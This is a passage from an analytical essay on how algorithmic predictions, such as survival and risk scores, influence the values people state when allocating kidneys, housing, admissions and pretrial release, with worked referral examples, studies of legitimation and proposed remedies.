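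Some people in the second study had to say immediately whether they agreed with the assessment. Those who rejected the claim that dependents mattered more to them chose the patient who would live longer 81% of the time. Their choices don't show that the assessment had any effect on them, such as a backlash, because people who already cared about life expectancy had good reason to reject the claim.

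The assessment contained no information about any patient, so new beliefs about the patients can't explain the 20-point effect. The effect suggests that a false statement about people's values can change the values they then state. Participants may have believed the statement, or they may have wanted to behave as an expert expected. The comparison with AI is less clear, because the groups may have differed in more than the source of the assessment. The researchers described the psychologists, but not the AI, as "experts", and they told participants that their answers would help either to train an AI or to develop a psychological test, depending on the group.

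### Experts, AI and predictions of one's own choice

A more recent paper, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), also found that human experts had more influence than AI. It used a version of Newcomb's paradox in which a participant can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1. The second contains $3 if a predictor has forecast that the participant will take only that box, and nothing if it has forecast that they will take both. The forecast is already made, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Nevertheless, 41% of people took only the second box when told that an AI had made the forecast, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents.

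The comparison with experts used everyday versions of the puzzle. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will go to interviews elsewhere. The candidate must then accept or decline an interview with another company. Across three such stories, the 303 participants gave up the available benefit in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

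This doesn't contradict the finding by Narayanan's group, because the task was very different. The prediction here was about what the participant would do, whereas theirs was about how long a patient would live. Participants also couldn't see the prediction before choosing, and what they received depended on the prediction. A candidate might decline the second interview because declining seems like a sign that they were predicted to be loyal. Somebody choosing between two kidney patients has no such reason to act as predicted, and has two other people's needs to weigh.

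The 10.6% figure is a poor baseline because the stories without a prediction also left out the rule that tied the reward to the participant's behaviour. Without that rule, participants had little reason to decline the interview or other benefit. The comparison between experts and AI doesn't have this flaw. Some participants said human experts were a more acceptable source of such predictions.

The three experiments plausibly had different results because people are more influenced by a source that seems suited to the question. They may expect an AI to be good at calculating survival and a psychologist to be good at judging character. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, and each used different wording, so it is unsafe to assume that an AI label always makes a prediction more persuasive.

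### Two scores for the same college applicant

Professionals who have a full file to read may respond less to a score than survey participants do. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with admissions officers at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and applications had increased. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant and could use it to decide which applications to read first. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

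The score estimated an applicant's chance of admission from the university's earlier decisions. A high score therefore meant that the university had admitted similar applicants more often than others, which may or may not have been a good policy.

The researchers used the same method to train two models, one on data from the 2020–21 cycle and the other on data from that cycle and the one before it. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. Those scores differed by about two points on average. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

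Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when shown the higher score and 4.0% when shown the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues see little evidence that which model's score officers saw affected their decisions. They also found no overall benefit from showing the higher score for applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

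Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of one percentage point, the upper end of the confidence interval, would mean that showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The study rules out a much larger effect, but it can't rule out one of this size, which would matter to applicants.

The published breakdown by size of disagreement also seems to contain a sign error. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, yet the table lists this effect as negative. With the signs corrected and both directions of disagreement combined, seeing the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 percentage points when the scores were three points apart and lowered them by about 4.3 percentage points when they were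 five apart. There is still no steady pattern, as Lee and colleagues conclude, and some of these groups contained very few admitted students. But the corrected figures are a reason to be cautious about treating the result as proof that officers ignored the difference.

Every officer saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment can't show whether having a score changes decisions. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it while ignoring small differences. Both models also learned from the same university's past decisions. If the university had undervalued some applicants, both models would score similar applicants too low, and choosing between the models at random would not reveal the effect of that shared error. The experiment is therefore evidence about how officers respond to arbitrary differences between models, and much weaker evidence about whether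 they resist a bias the models share.

### Online volunteers and professionals

Most of the evidence that predictions change stated priorities comes from people who were paid a small amount to answer hypothetical questions online, such as who should get a home or a kidney. Participants in the housing experiment received $3. About 87% identified only as white and 39% as female. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have engaged fully with the task, although they removed people who answered inconsistently.

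These conditions could exaggerate the effect of predictions. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation described using rules of thumb to simplify complicated choices. A worker who has to get through 29 pairs of patients has even more reason to look for a shortcut, and a survival percentage is an easy one. But a government might use an online survey to set priorities, and in that case evidence about online respondents is more relevant than evidence about admissions officers.

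The review by Lee and colleagues shows that studies of professionals give mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened child welfare calls used both an algorithm and their own judgment. The gap between their referral rates for investigating Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. Another study found that child welfare staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The Kentucky judges' overrides, by contrast, increased racial disparities. All these studies concern professionals' decisions, and a screener can correct a bad score without changing priorities.

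Transplant professionals also see predictions when they consider a kidney offer for an adult. UNOS's *Coming soon*, a notice to hospitals, announced a tool, available from January 18, 2023, that predicts how long similar patients will wait for an offer of a better kidney and the patient's risk of dying before the next offer. *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers* (McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) studied how such predictions affect decisions to accept a kidney. Surgeons have to estimate these risks anyway, so there is a strong case for giving them figures. The decision is whether one patient should take this kidney or wait for another, so an experiment on it can test whether predictions help surgeons serve that patient, but it can't show whether surgeons start to favour different patients.

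Kube and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with homelessness caseworkers, who face a conflict that online participants don't. Under current policy, caseworkers are supposed to put the households at greatest risk first, but evaluators often judge services by how many households return within two years. Predictions might push caseworkers further towards the households that would improve this figure, or years of experience might make them harder to influence than people new to the problem.

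### Would a biased score change the answers?

The housing experiment comes closest to covering every step from past policy to stated values. Providers made discretionary decisions, researchers fitted a model to the resulting records, and people who saw its predictions then expressed different priorities. But Kube and colleagues did not measure whether providers had treated comparable families unfairly, or how much any unfairness affected the predictions. They also did not vary the amount of bias, because all the predictions came from the same model. Their results support the claim that predictions change stated priorities, but cannot show how much of that change came from past unfairness.

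Bias in a prediction could also help the people whom the old policy harmed. Suppose that households A and B would do equally well if staff treated them fairly, with a medium chance of returning after a shelter stay and a low chance after transitional housing. But staff in transitional housing gave families like B less help in the past, so the model predicts a medium chance of return for B there. An outcome-oriented person then picks A, while a vulnerability-oriented person has no reason to prefer either.

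If the unfair treatment had happened in shelters instead, the model might predict a high chance of return for B after a shelter stay, with the other predictions unchanged. A vulnerability-oriented person would then pick B, so the bias would favour B. The outcome-oriented person would have no reason to prefer either household if they cared only about the result after transitional housing.

Who gains from a biased prediction thus depends on what people value, and the experiment suggests that seeing predictions makes people more outcome-oriented. If so, showing predictions would make respondents' answers depend more on past unfairness in transitional housing and less on past unfairness in shelters. In the first case, both the biased figure and the greater attention people pay to it could harm B.

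Researchers could test this by combining the housing tasks with the random assignment of scores in the admissions experiment. One group would see predictions fitted to the original records, and another would see predictions corrected for a known difference in past treatment. Both groups would read the same household descriptions, so any systematic difference in their answers would show how far the old treatment had affected people's choices. A later task in which everyone saw the same predictions could then show whether the old treatment had also affected their priorities. Neither the housing experiment nor the admissions experiment compared original and corrected predictions in this way, and the random assessments of people's values in the study by Chan's group were unrelated to past policy.

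## Legitimation: how a predicted pattern comes to look justified

Suppose everyone in the referral example accepts the predictions of 88% survival for group A and 83% for group B, and respondents to a public survey then rank B second. Many people may feel that B has no reason to complain, since the figures came from a computer and the public agreed with them. This is legitimation, in which people come to see an existing pattern as justified because a seemingly neutral source shows it.

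Legitimation can happen without a factual error or a persuasive argument. A respondent who thinks that patients in group B would have an 83% chance even with early referral has made a factual error, which a better figure would correct. Persuasion occurs when a respondent accepts an argument, such as one for saving as many lives as possible. Legitimation may not even change anyone's choice. After seeing the percentages, someone who would have picked the patient from group A anyway may stop thinking that the other patient has a grievance. Researchers can't detect that from choices alone, so they have to ask whether people find the result fair, whom they blame for it and whether they would do anything about it.

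### The missing moral premise

The inference from "group B usually does worse" to "group B should come later" moves from a claim about survival to one about priority, so it needs another premise, such as that people who are likely to do worse should come later. If the premise is instead that they should come first, the same 83% is a reason to put group B ahead. The philosopher David Hume is usually credited with the general point that no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from facts alone.

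Even someone who cares only about survival shouldn't accept this inference. Early referral adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival in either group, so an early appointment saves as many lives in B as in A. The gap between 88% and 83% is not evidence of where the next appointment would do more good.

Some people do believe that a scarce treatment should go to those with the best prognosis, and Persad and colleagues count this among the recognised principles of allocation. A respondent who accepts the premise after thinking about it has made a value judgement, which is what the survey asked for. Legitimation is a worry when people would reject the premise if they saw it written down, or would not apply it to a gap that unfair treatment had caused. There may be many such people. In Green and Chen's experiment, a risk score affected people's decisions without a matching change in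 the priorities they stated.

### Expected harms and expected gaps

Some psychological research suggests that people tend to treat what is usual as acceptable. In *Expectations bias moral judgments* (Powell, Schotsch and colleagues, 2022), participants compared similar harms to victims who had faced different risks beforehand. For example, a drunk driver killed one person on a Friday night and another on a Saturday morning. Participants found the unexpected harm more upsetting and were more likely to choose to prevent it. Powell and colleagues warn that this could reduce concern for the victims who most need help. A prediction of poor survival leads people to expect a bad outcome, so it might have the same effect, although these participants were not reading risk scores.

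A study of fairness ratings is closer to the referral example. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one version, a model trained only on Race A was right 95% of the time and a model trained only on Race B was right 85% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems for both groups: one with 95% accuracy for everyone, one with 90% accuracy for everyone, and one that kept the original 95% and 85%.

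When participants had no information about a difference between the groups, or knew there was none, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. When they saw a difference, they tended to judge the system that preserved it as fairer. Yet that system is worse for Race B than the one with 95% accuracy for everyone, and no better for Race A. Participants may have doubted that 95% for everyone was achievable, which would make their judgement technical as well as moral.

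Participants were also more willing to accept a gap if they thought cancer was harder to detect in one group. The paper is less clear about gaps that come from having less data on one group. According to the abstract, people found it fairer to preserve such gaps, but according to the introduction, they found gaps from imbalanced data collection less acceptable. Many participants came from computer science mailing lists and data science groups, so they may have known more than most people about why models differ in accuracy.

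### Less outrage at an algorithm

If people regard algorithms as neutral, they should be less suspicious of an unequal result when an algorithm produced it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) tested this in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* They found that people were less likely to see bias in decisions that produced gender or racial disparities when an algorithm, rather than a person, made them. People believed that an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies the same rules to everyone. Seeing less bias also led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. Members of stigmatised groups were also less likely to see bias when an algorithm made the decision.

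Bigman, Wilson and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from eight studies reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants in the first two studies read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An external audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where a self-learning algorithm in one version of the story, or a human resources specialist in the other, gave women's applications fewer stars than men's. The two versions were otherwise the same.

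The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 100. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Rating | Algorithm | Human | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective (first study, 230 people) | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Motivated by prejudice (first study) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Discriminatory (first study) | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
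| Moral outrage (second study, 770 people) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

The difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The first 240 people in the second study showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and did so. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result can produce false positives, but five replications also found less outrage at the algorithm. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.26, in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, to 0.80, in a study of race discrimination with 122 participants. The smallest effect came from the largest sample and is probably the best guide to the effect's size among the general public.

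Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI than others showed a larger difference in outrage, and those who said they knew least showed no difference. However, the employees were about as likely in one case as in the other to want an apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women.

In the third study, participants rated their outrage at the company once after learning who screened the applications and again after learning about the discrimination. Their average outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 when it used a person. The rise was smaller for the algorithm, which people had already objected to before they learned about the discrimination, but the final levels did not differ significantly. Participants were also asked whether men are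 statistically better than women at maths, and agreement was about 20 out of 100 in both groups. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding about stereotypes may therefore not hold in every setting, although one exploratory question is weak evidence against it.

In all these stories, participants knew that discrimination had occurred. They rated even the algorithm 80 out of 100 for being discriminatory. Survey respondents who are shown predicted survival normally get no such warning, so we can't estimate from the outrage studies how many would notice a problem. The studies suggest that people who learn about the problem later would blame a score less than a doctor who had treated patients unfairly.

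### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

Other experiments found that algorithms can make bias easier to see. Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), had people rate Airbnb listings or drivers shown with a name or photograph that revealed an irrelevant trait, such as race or age. In the first of the nine experiments, described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, participants rated how likely they were to rent each listing, then learned that hosts' race can bias such ratings. They next saw a set of ratings and judged, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings. The ratings were either their own, their own labelled as another person's or an algorithm's, or those of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

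People saw more bias in ratings labeled as an algorithm's than in ratings labeled as their own, even when the ratings were identical. In a final experiment, they were more likely to correct the ratings if they believed an algorithm had made them. Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that people check their own decisions for bias by asking whether they consciously thought about race, and usually conclude that they didn't. They can't do this for an algorithm, so they look at the results.

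Most of the apparent conflict with Bonezzi and Ostinelli comes from whom people compared the algorithm with. In the Airbnb experiments, participants saw more bias in the algorithm than in themselves, but about as much as in other people. Bonezzi and Ostinelli compared algorithms with other people and found that the algorithms looked less biased. The choice of comparison doesn't explain why the algorithm looked less biased than other people in one set of experiments but about as biased in the other.

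One possible explanation is that participants in the Airbnb experiments did not regard the algorithm as an independent judge, because they knew it had learned from human ratings. But telling people that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), an experiment about hiring. The warning about a particular bias may have mattered more, because participants learned what to look for just before they looked.

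The wording of the question matters too. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people rated risk assessments as less fair when an algorithm had supposedly made them than when a human had, even if the two were equally accurate and equally biased. Someone can consistently believe that an algorithm isn't prejudiced and that it shouldn't be judging people. Participants in the third study by Bigman and colleagues seem to have believed both. They thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, but less acceptable as a screener of applications (57 out of 100, compared with 73 for the specialist).

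This distinction matters for value elicitation because respondents, not the algorithm, choose between the patients. The objection that a machine shouldn't make such decisions therefore mostly doesn't apply, but respondents can still believe that a machine isn't prejudiced. They may be less suspicious of a model's survival prediction in a survey than they would be if the same model ranked the patients. No experiment has tested this directly.

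Recognising bias in an algorithm is also different from noticing its influence on oneself. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Respondents who similarly underestimate a biased algorithm's influence would sincerely describe their answers as their own.

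### When members of affected groups object

People in the groups that do worse have the most reason to challenge a prediction, but they don't always. In four studies in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from AI than from a person.

*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) describes two theories about how people respond when an algorithm discriminates against their own group. One is that members of low-status groups accept the result because they have internalised a sense of inferiority. The other is that they react against a restriction they see as unjust, which psychologists call reactance. Four experiments and an analysis of existing data, covering racial minorities, women and older adults, favoured reactance, but only under some conditions.

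People responded more negatively to the company when the discrimination came from unrepresentative training data or from a proxy, such as a postcode used in place of race. They didn't when it came from statistical classification, in which an algorithm uses factual historical information about a group. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that the first two seem improper for a machine because they look like human stereotyping, while statistical classification doesn't look like that.

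If this pattern holds in medicine, patients would object more readily to the algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for illness than to the 83% in the referral example. The 83% accurately summarizes what happened to group B, based on complete records that measure survival directly. It looks like the kind of statistical fact that people in these experiments tolerated, even though a past policy created the gap. Complaints from affected patients may therefore be a poor way to discover this kind of bias.

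### Judges who cite the score

Officials sometimes use a score deliberately to make a decision look justified. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about how they decide whether to release defendants before trial. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

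Many of the judges doubted the scores. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. The same judge detained a man with a low score who had carried a gun with a large magazine, a fact the score did not take into account. But judges also reported relying on scores when they had no time to read the file, and citing them when a decision might be unpopular. One admitted sometimes using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do".

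In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges typically opened by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they disagreed with the score, they said they were ruling despite it and gave a brief reason. Judges feared newspaper stories about people they had released, but nobody held them to account for jailing someone who would have done no harm. This fits Albright's suggestion that Kentucky judges followed recommendations partly because doing so reduced the blame they would face.

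Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions, but the judge who admitted using the score as a justification was describing a victim who wanted the defendant locked up, so the score helped to justify leniency. The interviews show that judges expect a score to make their decisions more acceptable to victims or voters, which gives them a reason to cite it. They can't show whether it has that effect.

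An official could cite both a score and a public survey. But if respondents saw the score before they answered, the survey isn't independent support for it. The official would be counting the same records twice, once as a prediction and once as public opinion.

### From survey answers to kidney weights

In their kidney exchange study, Freedman and colleagues fitted scores to survey answers and used them as tie-breakers, which shows how stated values could become policy. The healthy 30-year-old light drinker scored 1, the next profile 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer 0.003.

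The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Kidney patients and their donors joined and left the pool each day, and half of the proposed matches failed, as many do in practice. Without the scores, the program matched about 62% of the pairs in every profile. With the scores, it still matched about 62% of pairs overall, but pairs with the favoured profiles got more of the matches.

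Almost all of this effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match because of their blood types. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. The scores substantially raised or lowered the chance of a match for pairs with either problem, but made little difference to other pairs. Respondents who preferred younger patients were therefore mostly affecting people with the fewest options, although they were not told this in the survey.

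These respondents saw no survival predictions, so the weights can't have inherited bias from them. The researchers left race out of the attributes because most of the people they asked found it an unacceptable basis for priority. But if a later survey added a survival prediction based on records in which one racial group had received worse care, the prediction could bring a racial difference back into the choices. Respondents would then act on a difference linked to race without knowing it, and the designers could truthfully say that race was not one of the attributes.

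### Language models trained on the choices

A developer can also train a language model directly on people's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports an experiment in which 132 people each made 40 choices between two patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers used 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, to fine-tune (further train) four open-weight models, then tested the models on the remaining ten from each person.

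The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the choices correctly before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models' priorities moved towards the participants' priorities. For instance, they chose the lighter drinker more often and the patient with fewer dependents less often. A decision tree, a much simpler model that learned only from these choices, did about as well as the best language model. It predicted 78% of choices correctly without the coin option and 64% with it.

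The models were much worse at learning to recognize when people were undecided. None of them chose to flip a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A model that picks a patient when people would have left it to chance makes a disputed priority look settled.

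The researchers also tested larger models, which have since been superseded, without fine-tuning them. In controversial cases, these models gave more weight than people did to outcomes such as the years of life a patient would gain, and less to waiting time. A developer who saved money by asking such a model instead of the public would probably get answers that put more weight on outcomes, even if no prediction had influenced anyone.

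Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching people's choices, whatever the reasons behind them. If predictions had made the participants more outcome-oriented, a model could learn to prioritize outcomes too, even for patients without predictions. The experiment didn't test this because its profiles contained no predictions.

### Closing the loop

If officials act on the answers, the answers can change the next predictions. In the referral example, where early referral raises survival from 80% to 90%, a group's predicted survival is:

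predicted survival = 80% + 10% × share referred early

Suppose respondents see the predictions of 88% and 83% and give outcome-oriented answers, and officials respond by cutting B's early referrals from 30% to 20%. B's prediction then falls to 82%. If respondents instead read B's lower figure as a sign of need, and officials raise B's early referrals to 50%, B's prediction rises to 85%.

The table also shows what happens to group A if the groups are the same size and specialists have a fixed number of early appointments, so that A loses one for each one B gains, and vice versa.

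| Policy | A referred early | B referred early | A's prediction | B's prediction | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 80% | 30% | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| After outcome-oriented answers | 90% | 20% | 89% | 82% | 7 points |
| After need-oriented answers | 60% | 50% | 86% | 85% | 1 point |

With 1,000 patients in each group, 290 people die under all three policies. The outcome-oriented respondents wanted better survival, but their choice didn't improve it, because they considered how well each group was doing and not how much an appointment would help. Yet the new figures would seem to make their choice look right. Group B now does even worse than before, the score predicts this accurately, and officials can point to a survey in which the public put B second.

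If this happened again, all of A and 10% of B would be referred early, and the gap would grow to nine points. The gap would then stop growing, because everyone in A would already be referred early.

Need-oriented answers tend to shrink the gap that prompted them. After the first round, moving another five percentage points of early referrals from A to B would bring both groups to 55% and both predictions to 85.5%. Moving many more points would make A the group that seemed to need help.

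Entrenchment therefore doesn't always follow from the argument about inherited bias. In the housing experiment, people who had seen predictions were more often outcome-oriented, which gives some reason to expect the gap to widen, but nobody has measured how much such answers would change a real referral policy.

The loop would also be slow. A model that predicts five-year survival can't learn the full effect of a new referral policy until five years after the first patients enter it. In the meantime, respondents in a new survey would still see 88% and 83%, and officials acting on their answers could change the policy again before any record showed the effect of the first change.

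## Ways to elicit values without importing past policy

Designers who consult the public have at least six ways to keep an old policy from shaping the answers. Each targets one of the argument's later premises, but none can undo the unequal treatment in the first.

| Remedy | Premise it targets |
| --- | --- |
| Withhold predictions | Seeing a score changes the values people state |
| Ask for values first and show predictions afterwards | Seeing a score changes the values people state |
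| Remove race from the score | The score reproduces the old difference |
| Replace the score with policy-conditional predictions | The score reproduces the old difference |
| Show several defensible scores | The change in answers is more than the learning of a fact |
| Tell people how the score was made | The change in answers is more than the learning of a fact |

### Withholding predictions

The simplest remedy is to leave the survival row out of the survey. Respondents then choose between patients A and B based on waiting time, disease stage and past donation, so the survival score can't affect their answers.

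Respondents will still guess who would live longer, and an analyst can't see the guesses. Suppose half of them think a long wait leaves patients too weak to benefit from a kidney, so they tend to pass over those patients. The other half don't think this, and they favour patients who have waited. A model fitted to everyone's choices could give waiting time a weight near zero, although every respondent took it into account. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, describes the general result. When choices depend on context the analyst doesn't observe, the Bradley–Terry model recovers a blend of the values people apply in each context. The blend is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting method that rates each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

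Past policy can also influence the values people state when they aren't shown predictions. The race coefficient changed waiting times and disease stages, which people would still see. People also bring their own prejudices. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) asks whether learning preferences from stakeholders could perpetuate injustice, and quotes an account of decision-makers who relied heavily on economic status to judge social worth.

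Withholding predictions also removes information that most people consider relevant. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked 172 UK adults what should affect priority for a liver transplant, and 92.9% chose a higher predicted chance of survival.

### Withholding only some predictions

A designer could instead withhold only the predictions that the public rejects as grounds for priority. In the same survey, 78.6% wanted to give priority to patients who were more likely to take their medication, and 76.5% to those likely to drink less alcohol in future. Only 24.7% would give priority to patients predicted to be less likely to commit crimes, and 21.2% to those predicted to contribute more to society. Most respondents seem to accept predictions of behaviour when the behaviour affects how well the transplant works.

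However, they accept such predictions less readily than biological ones. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned stories in which patient X was twice as likely as patient Y to reject a new liver. In one story, X's immune system was more likely to attack the liver, and in the other, X was less likely to take anti-rejection drugs. Both predictions came from an AI algorithm that used a genetic test and was right 90% of the time. Of those who read the immune story, 91.9% found it acceptable to put Y first, compared with 69.8% of those who read the medication story.

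Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that there is no clear moral difference between the two cases. They concede that it is hard to justify holding patients responsible for things they haven't done yet, especially since a patient who dies without a transplant can't prove the prediction wrong. But they think the argument from benefit still holds, because a liver that fails helps nobody, whatever the cause. They also doubt that behaviour is always harder to predict. One early model of harmful drinking after a transplant had an AUC of 0.69, about the same as that of the score many countries use to rank liver patients by urgency.

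Similar accuracy doesn't show whether past policy shaped the records. Patients may miss doses because the drugs are expensive or the clinic is far away, and a health service can change the price and the distance. The survey attributed the risk to a genetic test, so its results don't show that people would accept a prediction learned from patients who couldn't afford their medication.

It may also be impossible to withhold behavioural predictions completely. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, includes hepatitis C status. The virus affects the liver directly but is also associated with injecting drugs and with drinking, so a survival estimate that uses hepatitis C status may contain a hidden prediction of behaviour.

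### Asking for values first

Under this remedy, respondents make their choices without predictions, then see the predictions and can revise. The first answers can't reflect the predictions, and the revisions show how much difference seeing them makes. This makes the survey longer, and its second half is hard to interpret because some people would change their answers anyway and others may stick to their first choice just to look consistent.

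People need to state their values before they see predictions, but they still need some context first. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes small experiments on sharing medical resources during an imaginary viral epidemic. Participants' preferences depended on who had received resources before and on how they expected an allocation to affect different social groups. The paper also proposes a mathematical model to infer preferences that change in this way.

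Suppose a respondent gives a patient one point for each percentage point of survival, and one point for every 10 percentage points by which the early referral rate of the patient's group fell below the other group's under the old policy. The patient from group A leads by 5 points on survival (88 − 83). The patient from group B gets 5 points for the referral gap, because doctors referred 80% of group A early and only 30% of group B. The two scores are equal, so the respondent is indifferent. An analyst whose model has no term for history would conclude that survival doesn't matter to this person. If the survey never mentions the history, the respondent picks the patient from group A.

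The same referral policy therefore lowers B's predicted survival and, for this respondent, strengthens B's claim. If a survey shows the prediction without the history, people see only the lower survival estimate, which counts against B.

### Removing race from the score

A developer can remove race from a formula and refit the rest, as OPTN did with the donor index in 2024. Two people who differ only in race then get the same result. But the formula can still reflect the effects of unequal treatment, because other inputs may be correlated with race.

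Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a developer removes group membership from the referral model but keeps the patient's postcode. In the first postcode, 90% of patients belong to group A, and in the second, 90% belong to group B. Doctors still decide on referrals by group, so survival is 88% in A and 83% in B wherever patients live. The model now predicts:

First postcode: 0.90 × 88% + 0.10 × 83% = 87.5%

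Second postcode: 0.10 × 88% + 0.90 × 83% = 83.5%

The average prediction is then 87.1% for patients in A and 83.9% for those in B. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.2, so almost two-thirds of it remains even though the model has no information about group membership.

If the developer also removes the postcode and every other correlated input, both groups get the same prediction, 85.5%. Nobody would prefer the patient from group A because of that number, but it is still wrong. Under the old policy it is 2.5 points too high for B and 2.5 too low for A, and under universal early referral it is 4.5 points too low for both. The deaths that late referral caused are still in the outcome records, and deleting inputs only averages them over both groups. Deleting race also doesn't fix a recorded outcome that is a poor proxy, as with health spending or arrests.

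If developers delete race from their data as well as from the formula, they also prevent anyone from checking how the score treats each group. Some scholars would go further and use race to correct for past injustice, for example by lowering the risk scores of groups that the police have watched too closely. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested how 1,193 Americans react to algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups when candidates are otherwise similar. In both hiring and bail decisions, participants on average preferred an algorithm that treated everyone equally. In the bail experiment, they rated an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about as poorly as one that favoured privileged groups, although participants who weren't White rated the first more highly than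 White participants did. The experiments did not test a correction that aims at accuracy and gives nobody extra priority, and people might react differently to that.

### Replacing the score with policy-conditional predictions

A policy-conditional prediction uses the referral rates of the policy under consideration instead of the old ones, so if doctors will refer everyone early, the patients with predictions of 88% and 83% both get 90%. The figures change because the new policy changes what will happen to the patients, which removing race does not do. The survey has to name the policy, such as "90% if doctors refer this patient early", or respondents may think that late referrals have already ended.

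The equality depends on an assumption that nobody can verify from the records, namely that patients whom doctors referred late would have done as well as the others if doctors had referred them early. Suppose doctors tended to refer the healthier patients early, and this explains 4 of the 10 points between 90% and 80%. Early referral would then have raised survival among the late-referred patients only to 86%. The predictions under universal early referral become:

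Group A: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 86% = 89.2%

Group B: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 86% = 87.2%

A two-point gap remains because group B has more of the less healthy patients. The old records look the same in both cases unless doctors recorded the health differences. The estimate also assumes that specialists can see nearly twice as many patients early without care getting worse.

For setting priorities, the policy-conditional figure is usually still the better one to show, provided that the survey also shows how uncertain it is.

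### What the US kidney committee saw

OPTN tried something similar when it developed continuous distribution, its plan to replace categories of candidates with a single points score for each organ. It started with lungs. According to OptumHealth Education (2022), analysts worked out the priorities implicit in the earlier lung policy and found that the distance between donor and recipient accounted for 81% of the score. OPTN then asked people directly about their values. The new lung score, which Dale and colleagues date to March 2023, has six components, including predicted survival after a transplant.

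For kidneys, OPTN ran the values exercise that Larkin reported in early 2022, then showed its committee simulated outcomes. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) describes how the committee began with deliberately extreme weights to learn what each one did. In the simulations, less weight on waiting time lowered transplant rates for Black candidates and for people who had spent more than five years on dialysis. More weight on short distances reduced travel but also meant fewer transplants for patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Few people could have worked out these effects for themselves, which is a reason to show predictions.

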